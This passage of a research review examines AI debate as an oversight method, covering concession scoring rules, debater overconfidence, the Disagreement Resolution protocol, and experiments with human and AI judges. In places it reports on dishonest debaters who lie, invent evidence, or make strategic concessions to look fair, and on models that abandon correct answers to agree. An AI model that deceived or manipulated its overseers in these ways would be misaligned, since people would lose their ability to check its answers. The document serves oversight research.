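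In the essay's example, a person finds $100 and asks what to do with it. One AI system recommends a kitten. The other objects that the person might have to move somewhere that bans pets, and recommends donuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the second system gains one point and the first loses two. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first system gains one point and the second loses two. The second system then concedes without losing any more points, and each finishes with minus one.

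A reply that convinces the judge earns one point, but it then loses two if the opponent defeats it. If the chance of defeat is *r*, the reply earns 1 − 2*r* points on average, which is positive only if *r* is less than one half. A true reply should meet that condition more often than a false one.

The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate may stop before the opponent answers. Suppose a debater gets one point for a convincing but false reply, which the opponent is certain to refute if the debate continues, and the chance of stopping first is *p*. With a penalty of one point, the reply's expected score is 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, so the debater still gains on average by lying. With a penalty of two, the expected score is 2*p* − 1, which is negative if the debate is more likely to continue than to stop.

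This works only if false replies are easier to defeat than true ones. If a debater can answer any argument, true or false, with a reply that fools the judge, it is safest to concede early whether or not the argument is true. Honest debaters would also concede true statements early, because they have no reason to dispute them, so the judge cannot tell from a quick concession whether the debater is honest. The scoring is also no longer zero-sum, which may give debaters a reason not to point out each other's mistakes. After a discussion with a reader, abramdemski added a note to the essay conceding that it gives little reason to prefer this scoring.

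### Appearances and tactics

An honest debater that admits mistakes may look weak to the judge if its opponent admits none. The 2020 instructions partly guard against this, because they have the judge look for lies rather than count the points each side has won. But they also tell the judge that one debater never misleads, and a judge could conclude that a debater that admits a mistake is not that one.

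A dishonest debater may concede trivial points to seem fair-minded. *The Code of the Debater*, a handbook for competitive debaters, treats willingness to concede parts of a case as a matter of strategy. Judges have little reason to give credit for such concessions, since a debater that cares only about winning will also concede points it doesn't need, but they might give credit anyway.

These arguments about how judges might behave are not based on experimental results. A limited search, mainly of papers published since January 2025, found no controlled tests of a rule to concede valid points. Barnes and colleagues used the rule in their debates but did not compare debates with and without it. In August 2020, Barnes called for people to test the whole set of rules, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of conceding. Barnes and Christiano's summary of the later rules does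 not mention conceding. Under those rules, debaters must give something up to pursue a dispute, and a debater that refuses lets the disputed point go, much as if it had conceded.

### Debaters who overrate their case

A debater can also fail to concede because it misjudges its chances of winning. The most relevant evidence comes from Prasad and Nguyen, who ran 60 debates between ten language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on six policy motions adapted from a world championship for school debaters. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. The two sides wrote each pair of speeches at the same time, and their rebuttals had to quote the claims they attacked. After each speech, the model privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained its reasoning.

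The two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, so the confidence of well-calibrated debaters would average 50% whatever the merits of the motion. The models' confidence averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with more than 75% confidence.

Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself, so neither side could be the stronger model:

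| Condition | Confidence after opening | Confidence at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Model told that its opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Model also told that its chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Both sides can see each other's stated confidence | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Telling the models their odds of winning corrected their initial confidence, but it still rose as they argued. People can be overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their individual estimates varied far more than the models' did.

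The experiment cannot show which debaters deserved to win. Prasad and Nguyen tried a panel of six AI judges, but the judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of them. The two sides' estimates alone still show that the debaters were overconfident. The timing may explain part of the rise in confidence, since each model stated its confidence after writing its own speech but before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. A well-calibrated debater would still have allowed for that unseen speech.

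The results are indirect evidence about concession. The models argued about policies with no agreed correct answer, and nobody offered them the choice to concede a point. They were also told that shifting or contradicting their own arguments would damage their credibility. All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may judge their chances better.

The experiment also measured confidence in winning the whole debate, but the decision to cede depends on whether a debater thinks it is more likely to win by ceding or by challenging. In the invented example, a debater facing a valid minor objection wins 20% of the time if it challenges and 50% if it cedes. If it overrates both chances by 30 points, it estimates 50% for challenging and 80% for ceding, so it still cedes. If it estimates 60% for challenging and 55% for ceding, it challenges, and its real chance of winning falls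 from 50% to 20%. Overconfidence prevents concessions only if debaters overrate their ability to defend the disputed point more than they overrate the rest of their case. Prasad and Nguyen's figures do not show whether the models did that.

If debaters are too confident to concede valid points, better prompts may help a little. When Prasad and Nguyen told each model to consider both why it might win and why its opponent might, average confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1% during the debate. The models still began and ended well above 50%, so the prompt mainly limited how much the debate raised their confidence. Training may do more, because a debater that keeps challenging valid minor objections will lose debates it could have won and so receive less reward.

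## Does the judge do better when debaters may change their answer?

Jiang and colleagues let debaters adopt each other's answers, not just concede points, in a protocol they call Disagreement Resolution. Weak AI judges picked the correct answer 62.1% of the time under this protocol, compared with 49.2% when each debater had to keep its answer. The judges contributed very little to this gain because they accepted almost every answer the debaters agreed on, so the protocol is reliable only if the debaters tend to agree on correct answers.

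### How Disagreement Resolution works

1. Two models answer the same multiple-choice question independently and explain their reasoning.
2. If their answers differ, each reads the other's answer and reasoning. It lists every concrete conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each model keeps its answer or changes it, restates its reasoning and reports low, medium or high confidence.
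4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, for at most five turns.
5. A judge who took no part in the exchange reads it and gives the final answer. The judge knows whether the models agree and may reject an answer they share.

The aim is for the models either to agree or to isolate the crux, the specific point on which their disagreement depends. In one question, the models had to give an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 6. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, which is correct because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. In the first turn, each model found the other's argument better, so they swapped answers. In the second turn, they swapped back. In the third, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 again and Claude kept it. Claude identified the crux only then, noting that GPT-4o's solution, 3 × 7 + 3, left out one of the sevens.

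When the same models debated this question with fixed answers, GPT-4o had to defend 6 for five rounds. Claude pointed out the missing seven in the fourth round, and the judge cited this objection in ruling for 3/7. Both protocols produced the correct answer, but the judge saw the decisive objection as a point in dispute only in the fixed-answer debate.

### What the experiment found

The questions came from three sets that are hard even for strong models: GPQA, which covers graduate-level science; SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines; and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. One pair of debaters was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was two open models, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the debaters. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which exactly one debater was initially right,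 which left 367 for GPT-4o and Claude and 253 for GLM and Kimi, a total of 620.

The study compared Disagreement Resolution with three alternatives. In debate, each model defended its own first answer for five rounds. With two independent consultants, each model argued for its answer over five turns without seeing the other's arguments. In the third, the judge answered alone. The table also shows how often the stronger model of each pair was right before any exchange.

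| Source of the answer | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve conditions (two pairs, three question sets and two judges), and in eight the difference was statistically significant. The two conditions where it did not beat debate both involved GPT-4o and Claude.

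The judge's 19.6% accuracy when working alone is a misleading baseline, because it had to choose among all the options, whereas after a debate it had only two candidates, one of which was correct. After the debates, these judges did no better than if they had picked between the two answers at random. On Humanity's Last Exam, their accuracy after debate ranged from 33% to 44%, so the wrong side usually won. Disagreement Resolution therefore beat a form of debate that was not working, and the result is weaker evidence of how it would compare with a form that works.

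Jiang and colleagues say the two interactive protocols generally outperform independent consultants, except with GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam. Their results support this only for Disagreement Resolution, which beat independent consultants in nine of twelve conditions. Debate beat them in four, and its average was almost eight points lower. With GPT-4o and Claude, independent consultants also did better on average than Disagreement Resolution. For these judges, reading two separate arguments was usually more useful than reading the same models argue with each other.

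The choice of questions also limits what the 62.1% means. Selecting them requires the answer key, which nobody would have in practice. The selection leaves out every question on which both models start with the same wrong answer. Disagreement Resolution can't help with those questions because the models already agree, and such cases could be common on questions as hard as those in Humanity's Last Exam.

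### How little the judge decides

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the debaters reached agreement 607 times across both pairs. The judge adopted their answer 605 times, even though its instructions were to check the shared reasoning and override any agreement it distrusted. Only 12 exchanges ended in disagreement.

Leaving out small error terms, Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy as

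accuracy ≈ P(both debaters end on the right answer) + *q* × P(they still disagree),

where *q* is the judge's chance of choosing the right side of a remaining disagreement. The second probability was about 2%, so even a perfect judge of the remaining disputes would have added very little. Accuracy depended on how often the debaters converged on the truth.

A user could have done slightly better by ignoring the exchange and always taking the stronger model's first answer, which was right 64.6% of the time. The user would need to know which model is stronger, but public test results often show this. Kimi and GLM together were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 64.9% for Kimi alone, but GPT-4o and Claude together were right only 56.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for Claude alone.

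A further experiment gives better evidence that the exchange itself helps. Jiang and colleagues randomly removed questions until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so always following one model would give about 50% accuracy. Averaged over the twelve conditions, Disagreement Resolution reached about 59% accuracy and debate about 42%. The models moved towards the truth more often than away from it, but when GPT-4o and Claude reached agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, their answer was right only 34% to 36% of the time.

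Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate also disappeared as the judge improved. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a stronger judge of the debaters GPT-4o and Claude, and ranked the three judges by their unaided accuracy on each question set. Disagreement Resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger ranks. These differences are small and come from one pair of debaters. They fit the idea that a capable judge can learn from a dispute but has little to do once the debaters have settled it. People may also learn more than weak models do from debaters with fixed sides, since the human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment corrected their judgments through debate.

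### The theorem about weak judges

Jiang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently weak judge does better with Disagreement Resolution than with debate if the debaters are well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right. They measure calibration by the Brier score β, the average squared difference between a debater's stated confidence in its answer and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower scores are better. A debater who is 75% confident scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 when right and 0.75² = 0.5625 when wrong.

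The argument has four steps:

- If a debater is on the wrong side of 50% confidence, its squared error is at least one quarter. This can therefore happen at most 4β of the time.
- If debaters never settle on an answer that they consider more likely wrong than right, each ends with a wrong answer at most 4β of the time.
- The chance that at least one of the two ends with a wrong answer is then at most 8β, so both end with the right answer at least 1 − 8β of the time.
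- A judge who nearly always accepts agreement is right at least about 1 − 8β of the time. A judge too weak to follow a debate is right about half the time.

Disagreement Resolution is thus guaranteed to win only if β is below about 0.0625. The experiment could not meet this condition because Jiang and colleagues converted low, medium and high confidence into 25%, 50% and 75%. Even a model that was always right and always highly confident would have scored exactly 0.0625. The theorem therefore cannot explain the measured advantage, although the experiment may still show that the protocol works for other reasons.

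The measured scores don't show good calibration either. The debaters scored about 0.10 when they kept or adopted the right answer and about 0.50 when they kept or adopted the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models were well calibrated when right and badly calibrated when wrong, but a model that was 70% confident in everything would score 0.09 when right and 0.49 when wrong. The models' confidence apparently had little to do with whether they were right, much like that of the debaters Prasad and Nguyen tested.

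A related proof shows why the protocol is meant only for judges weaker than the debaters. Suppose two equally poor debaters always settle on the answer one of them gave first. The answer they agree on is right half the time, so a judge who could have done better alone does worse by trusting it.

Jiang and colleagues assume that debaters follow instructions. They also tested a mild departure from this assumption by prompting one debater at a time to flatter the other and push for quick agreement. On 126 GPQA questions, accuracy stayed between 67% and 68%. This is only slightly reassuring about debaters deliberately agreeing on a falsehood, because the prompt changed how the debater behaved but didn't give it a falsehood to defend.

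### How often the debaters agreed on a wrong answer

An agreement trap can occur without bad intent. Exactly one debater was right at the start of each exchange, so in every trap in this experiment, one model gave up the correct answer while its partner held on to the wrong one, at least in the final turn.

The published accuracy figures imply that, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, 35% to 38% of the answers debaters agreed on were wrong, or roughly 220 of 607. The share was about 40% for GPT-4o and Claude and about 30% for GLM and Kimi. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude agreed on a wrong answer about six times in ten.

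This happened partly because GPT-4o changed its answer so readily. It switched in 86% of its recorded moves, against 46% for Claude, so the pair's result depended mostly on Claude. When Claude became less reliable on harder questions, GPT-4o did little to counter its errors. Kimi kept its answer in 65% of its moves and GLM in 35%, and this pair often agreed within two turns.

The judge ruled wrongly in about half of the debates, so agreement traps did not make Disagreement Resolution less accurate than debate. But in a debate, one side defends the correct answer, and a better judge could recognise it. After an agreement trap, the judge would have to reconsider an answer that two models more capable than itself have agreed on.

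### Would it help to freeze the answers?

A developer could prevent agreement traps by forbidding debaters to change their answers, but then debaters couldn't correct their mistakes. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, measured both effects in panels of three copies of one model. The panels used multi-agent debate to answer multiple-choice questions, with three rounds of discussion before the final vote. A collapse is a change from a correct majority to a wrong one, and a correction is the reverse.

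Average accuracy can hide changes in both directions. On 200 questions, discussion among a panel of GLM-4.6 copies turned six correct majority answers into wrong ones and five wrong majority answers into correct ones, so accuracy only fell from 76.0% to 75.5%.

Li and colleagues recorded 253 collapses in 6,925 panel discussions. For 6,525 of these discussions, they calculated the effect of keeping the first majority answer. This would have prevented 251 collapses but also 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. It would be worthwhile only if a collapse were at least 3.2 times as harmful as a missed correction.

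Freezing answers selectively might work better, since 59% of collapses began in the first round. One such rule restored the initial majority answer whenever the majority changed in round one. On a separate set of 1,255 discussions with many collapses, it prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. The rule could do harm where corrections are more common, because early changes also preceded many corrections. Li and colleagues also tried to predict risky discussions from how easily each model changed its answers beforehand, but the best rule they found never froze any discussion.

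Unlike Disagreement Resolution, these panels had no judge, used copies of one model as debaters, and did not require the debaters to disagree at the start. Freezing answers in the panels also made the first majority final, whereas in a debate with fixed answers the judge still decides between them. The study is therefore good evidence that banning changes can hurt more than it helps, but the figure of 804 corrections does not apply to a debate between two different models before a judge.

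### Do debaters agree because of the arguments?

Agreement is more informative if the models reached it by examining the evidence than if they gave way to each other. Jiang and colleagues did not separately test which of these happened. Shu (2026) did, in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, by having seven models from different companies judge whether code was correct. After one round in which each model saw the others' verdicts and excerpts from their reasoning, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and 96.3% of verdict changes were toward the majority.

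Three control conditions show how little of this depended on argument:

- Models that took a second look without seeing the others produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity.
- Models that saw the others' real verdicts but no reasoning produced about 92%.
- Models that saw random verdicts with standard justifications produced 69%, and nearly nine in ten of their changes followed the invented majority.

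Before the discussion, the models disagreed on two thirds of the cases the panel got wrong. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu therefore recommends checking the answers before the models see one another's views or reconsider. The figures come from the 291 pieces of code, out of 600, on which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, and these were easier than the rest. Also, two debaters, unlike a panel, have no majority to follow. Even so, the experiment shows that different models can converge quickly without becoming more accurate, and that some of the agreement under Disagreement Resolution may come from asking each model to think again.

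Li and colleagues compared peer discussion with private revision, in which each copy saw only its own earlier response. Private revision was between 1.4 and 4.8 points less accurate than discussion when they counted ties as wrong. When they gave ties partial credit, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of discussion to 0.4 points against it. Seeing the other copies' answers helped panels avoid ties, but it may have done little to help them choose the right answer.

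Changing an answer seems to help most when the change goes against the group. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logical reasoning, models overturned a wrong consensus relatively rarely, but these reversals contributed most to final accuracy. Majority pressure made models less likely to correct errors independently. A protocol that rewards agreement for its own sake could therefore discourage these reversals.

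### Cooperation without changing sides

Debaters can also cooperate while each defends its own side. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested this on a task where models look for errors in another model's work. In their collaborative protocol, each debater defends an assigned verdict but must state the opponent's strongest correct point and either accept it or say where it stops applying. Each debater must also name one way its own argument could fail. This is close to requiring debaters to concede valid points, but the instructions also ask them to seek the truth together, verify quotations and report their confidence, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of conceding.

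Chen and colleagues compared this collaborative protocol with competitive debate and with consensus-seeking, in which the models revise their answers towards agreement. They used the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of real errors found with the share of alleged errors that are real, giving more weight to the first. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as judge, the collaborative protocol averaged 83.5 over ten runs, consensus-seeking 82.1 and competitive debate 62.1. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 on its own. Competitive debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, which led the judge to miss many errors. Models seeking consensus tended to repeat each other, and stronger models sometimes gave up correct verdicts to agree with weaker ones.

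Part of the gap arose because models under the collaborative protocol debated only if their first verdicts differed, while competitive debaters argued about every response. Competitive debate improved under the same restriction but still did worse than collaborative debate.

The choice of score is a more serious problem. About 62% of the responses contained errors, so a detector that labeled every response as wrong would get an F2 score of about 89, higher than any protocol's score. The results show that competitive debate made the judge miss errors, but they are weak evidence that the collaborative protocol helped it distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

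Chen and colleagues also prove that, if collaborative debaters want to inform the judge, the best equilibrium of collaborative debate does at least as well as the worst equilibrium of competitive debate. The proof shows that competition alone does not guarantee useful arguments, which is compatible with experiments in which competitive debate helps.

In most of these tests, the judge was the same model as one of the debaters. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing oversight by a weaker judge when they used two copies of GPT-4o-mini as debaters and the smaller Mistral-7B as judge. The average F2 score was 74.4 with collaborative debate and 53.2 with competitive debate. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 without any debate, so on this measure, using one debater's own verdict would have been better than either kind of debate.

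## Do debates make human judges more accurate?

The debaters who could change their answers argued before AI judges, but in studies with human judges, debaters have nearly always had to keep their sides. The earliest of these studies found no benefit from debate. In later ones, people who could not see the text under discussion were about ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. On questions about real scientific facts, people were also more accurate after debate than in their first answers, but the evidence that debate beat consultancy was weaker.

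### Debates about a hidden story

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and a sequel with the same result for two-turn debate. People wrote the arguments, and the questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of these studies, short debates did not make judges more accurate when the judges lacked full access to the text.

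A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result with longer debates on questions from the same collection. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The study used only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but all got right with unlimited time. The judge chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and could question the debaters in every round.

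| Who argued | Judge accuracy with debate | Judge accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The difference with human debaters was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and the test treated sessions as independent even though several questions could come from one story. The comparison was also not fully controlled, because the team added consultancy four months into data collection and the group of debaters changed over that time.

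Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, apparently because GPT-4 argued badly. It often reused quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It also lied poorly, and an opponent is more useful against a good liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

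*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) showed that debates between language models could help human judges too. For each argument, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts and then picked the one it rated most likely to persuade a judge. Each debate had three rounds, with 150 words per debater per round, and software marked which quotations came from the story. The judges were 21 paid annotators, whom the team selected from 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well.

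These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. The advantage over consultancy was significant both when judges only read the transcript and when they could take part. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Persuasiveness helped debaters defending the right answer more than those defending the wrong one, as hoped in the 2018 proposal.

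The studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit. The length of the debates may be part of the reason. In Michael and colleagues' study, a quarter of the judges' mistakes in human debates came when the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other's opening speech.

### What the hidden text contributes

Some of the gain in the hidden-text studies may have come simply from showing judges the right passage. Khan and colleagues' judges started at 60% accuracy, while people who read the whole story score at least 89% on such questions. Debate closed almost all of that gap, but a search tool that found the right passage might have closed much of it too.

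Debate's advantage over consultancy came from who chose the passages, since consultants also quote the text. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges did better with human debaters than with human consultants, even though the debaters revealed less of the story on average (3.5%, against 5.8% for consultants). In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who wanted to hide it. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence.

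This benefit of having an opponent applies only to judges who lack the text. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verifiable evidence. They point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

Judges also have few prior opinions to overcome when the debate is about a fictional story. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge began with 45% to 55% confidence in each answer. Real supervisors often have a view before the debate starts.

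### Judges who already have a view

In *AI debate aids assessment of controversial claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues studied such judges using factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and separated judges with mainstream beliefs from sceptical ones. Carro and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy in that study, and that human judges improved, though they started from a higher level and improved less than the judges in Carro and colleagues' own experiment. AI judges given a persona along with their beliefs were more accurate than both people and AI judges without a persona.

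People are likely to have firm opinions about a pandemic they lived through, so Carro and colleagues looked for topics on which opinions were weaker and most people lacked the relevant expertise. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, quantum computers and planets around other stars, and wrote ten questions about each. They showed each person only one debate, so that earlier debates could not affect anyone's judgment.

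Each question has a true and a false statement, and each statement fits a broader belief about the topic. In one example, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement is that the government supported exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. It fits the broader belief that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

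The experiment had four steps:

1. A participant chose between the two broad beliefs. This divided the judges into roughly equal groups with correct and mistaken beliefs.
2. The participant chose between the two specific statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote their arguments simultaneously in each of three rounds.
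4. The participant answered again and gave a new confidence.

In the consultancy condition, the same model was the consultant. The team recruited about 690 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept 507 responses after removing people who rushed or failed an attention check. The team told participants not to look anything up. The debaters had no tool for verifying quotations, so the judge had to rely on the arguments and general knowledge.

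### A gain from 41.3% to 57.6%

The experiment had five conditions. The table gives the number of judges behind each result, with some of these numbers calculated from the published percentages. They add up to 493, fewer than the 507 responses the team reports keeping. The figures for the last two groups are from before they discussed the question.

| What the judges saw | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
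|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The main result is that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, an increase that remained significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.028). Of the 92 judges, 23 changed their answer, 19 from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. Most of the improvement came from judges with a mistaken broad belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below half.

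This gain probably overstates the typical effect, because the group happened to start well below 50%. Its final score, 53 correct answers out of 92, is not clearly better than guessing. Including the two groups that later discussed the question gives a steadier estimate, since they had also read a debate and answered again before any discussion. Across all three groups, 58 people moved to the right answer and 25 moved away from it, and accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is smaller than the headline figure, but the evidence for it is stronger.

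Consultancy changed more judges' minds than debate did, but it did not make them more accurate. Of the 80 consultancy judges, 18 gave up a right answer and 16 gave up a wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, while that of the 92 debate judges rose from 58 to 68. This is what one would expect if judges find consultants persuasive, since the consultants are wrong half the time.

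Carro and colleagues tested whether each group improved, but they report no direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. The final scores differ by nine points, and with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The debate group improved by about 19 points more than the consultancy group, but part of that difference may reflect its lower starting score. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that debate corrects people's first answers and weaker evidence that it does so better than consultancy.

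The result is also relevant to Khan and colleagues' worry about unverified evidence. Debate helped somewhat even though the liar could make things up, perhaps because judges can check a claim about the real world against other things they know. Someone who has heard of Concorde will find it hard to believe that supersonic airliners never flew. Judges can't make this kind of check when the question is about a fictional story or a field they know nothing about. The questions also required specialist facts but no long chain of reasoning. No domain expert had checked the statements.

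### When to trust a confident judge

If confident verdicts are more reliable, a supervisor can accept those and send the rest for further checking. All three of the later studies support this to some degree:

- Khan and colleagues' judges were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of the debates they only read, and were right in 94% of those.
- Michael and colleagues' judges were right in 88% of the human debates in which they were at least 95% confident. This is better than their overall 84%, but it shows that their most confident verdicts were overconfident.
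- Among Carro and colleagues' judges with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right, but that threshold kept only 27.6% of the verdicts.

Judges' confidence is less useful on unfamiliar scientific questions. After the team discarded most of the verdicts, one in four of the rest was still wrong. Confidence also does not show whether a judging method works, because consultancy raised it the most.

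### Does the correction carry over to related questions?

Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate corrects a judge's wider understanding of a topic as well as one answer, which would make debate more valuable. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

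These judges were right 58.4% of the time after the debate, almost the same as the 57.6% for judges who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the evidence is weak because 58.4% was not significantly above chance. Given the size of the groups, the true accuracies could also differ by 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the similar scores do not show that the benefit is equal. The questions before and after the debate were different, so some of the rise from 50.6% may come from a difference in difficulty.

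Even a clear result would show only a limited kind of transfer. The debaters had to argue from the same broad belief throughout a topic, so the debate about American policy also covered whether supersonic airliners had existed. A judge who learned that these airliners had existed would know most of the answer to the accident question, but that knowledge would not make the judge better at assessing the next argument.

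### Groups of judges

Human accuracy was highest when judges' answers were combined by voting. Carro and colleagues grouped the existing answers of 216 judges into 72 sets of three, each from judges who had read the same debate. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant. After the debate, the two voting rules differed by two groups out of 72, which is a poor reason to prefer weighting.

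Voting also seems to have added nothing beyond the usual benefit of averaging out individual errors. If three judges are each right 58.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time, close to what simple voting achieved. By the same arithmetic, voting makes errors more likely when each judge is usually wrong. In groups where most members held the mistaken broad belief, even weighted voting was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate.

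Discussing the debate in a group did not make people more accurate. Groups of two to four people discussed their debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the question with two AI models, one assigned to each answer, improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this change was not statistically significant.

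### Why the debaters could not concede

Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.5 not to concede or abandon its assigned statement. They also told it to argue from the matching broad belief and never assume the opposite one, because developers train such models to be truthful and a model defending a falsehood might drift towards the truth. Both debaters would then be making the same claim in different words, and the judge would have nothing to decide.

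In the question about supersonic flight, for example, a debater defending the false statement could admit that Concorde flew and add that the American government had paid for research and later lost interest. Both claims are compatible with a ban on supersonic flights. The extra requirement prevents this by making the debater deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

The requirement kept the two sides' positions apart, but it may also have made the lie easier to catch. A dishonest debater who is free to choose would rather defend a modest claim than an extreme one, as the ambiguous iceberg argument in the OpenAI experiments showed. But without the requirement, a truthful debater might have admitted that its assigned statement was wrong, which would have helped the judge more than any rebuttal. Nobody can tell which effect is larger until someone runs the experiment without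 the requirement.

The instructions prohibited debaters from changing their answers, which Jiang and colleagues allowed. They did not expressly forbid a debater to accept a single objection while still defending its statement, but it could not accept one that depended on the opposing broad belief. The experiment therefore shows that people can benefit from debaters who never give up their side, but not whether debaters who conceded valid points would help them more or less.

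### The same debates before AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight AI models as well. Without any instructions about what to believe, their accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
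| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the debate had little room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it. The order of the arguments strongly affected the small models. Gemma's accuracy declined because it favored whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second.

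To create judges with mistaken beliefs, the team also told models what to believe about each topic. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its assigned belief, raising its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was correct and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was mistaken, though neither change was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a mistaken belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the team told the judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective for sufficiently strong reasons. A model that kept the false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

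Panels of AI judges had the same assigned beliefs, and larger panels were no more accurate than small ones. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%. The drop came from panels whose majority had started with the correct belief. In panels that didn't have to reach a consensus, a lone judge with the correct belief gave up the right answer more often than a lone judge with the mistaken belief adopted it.

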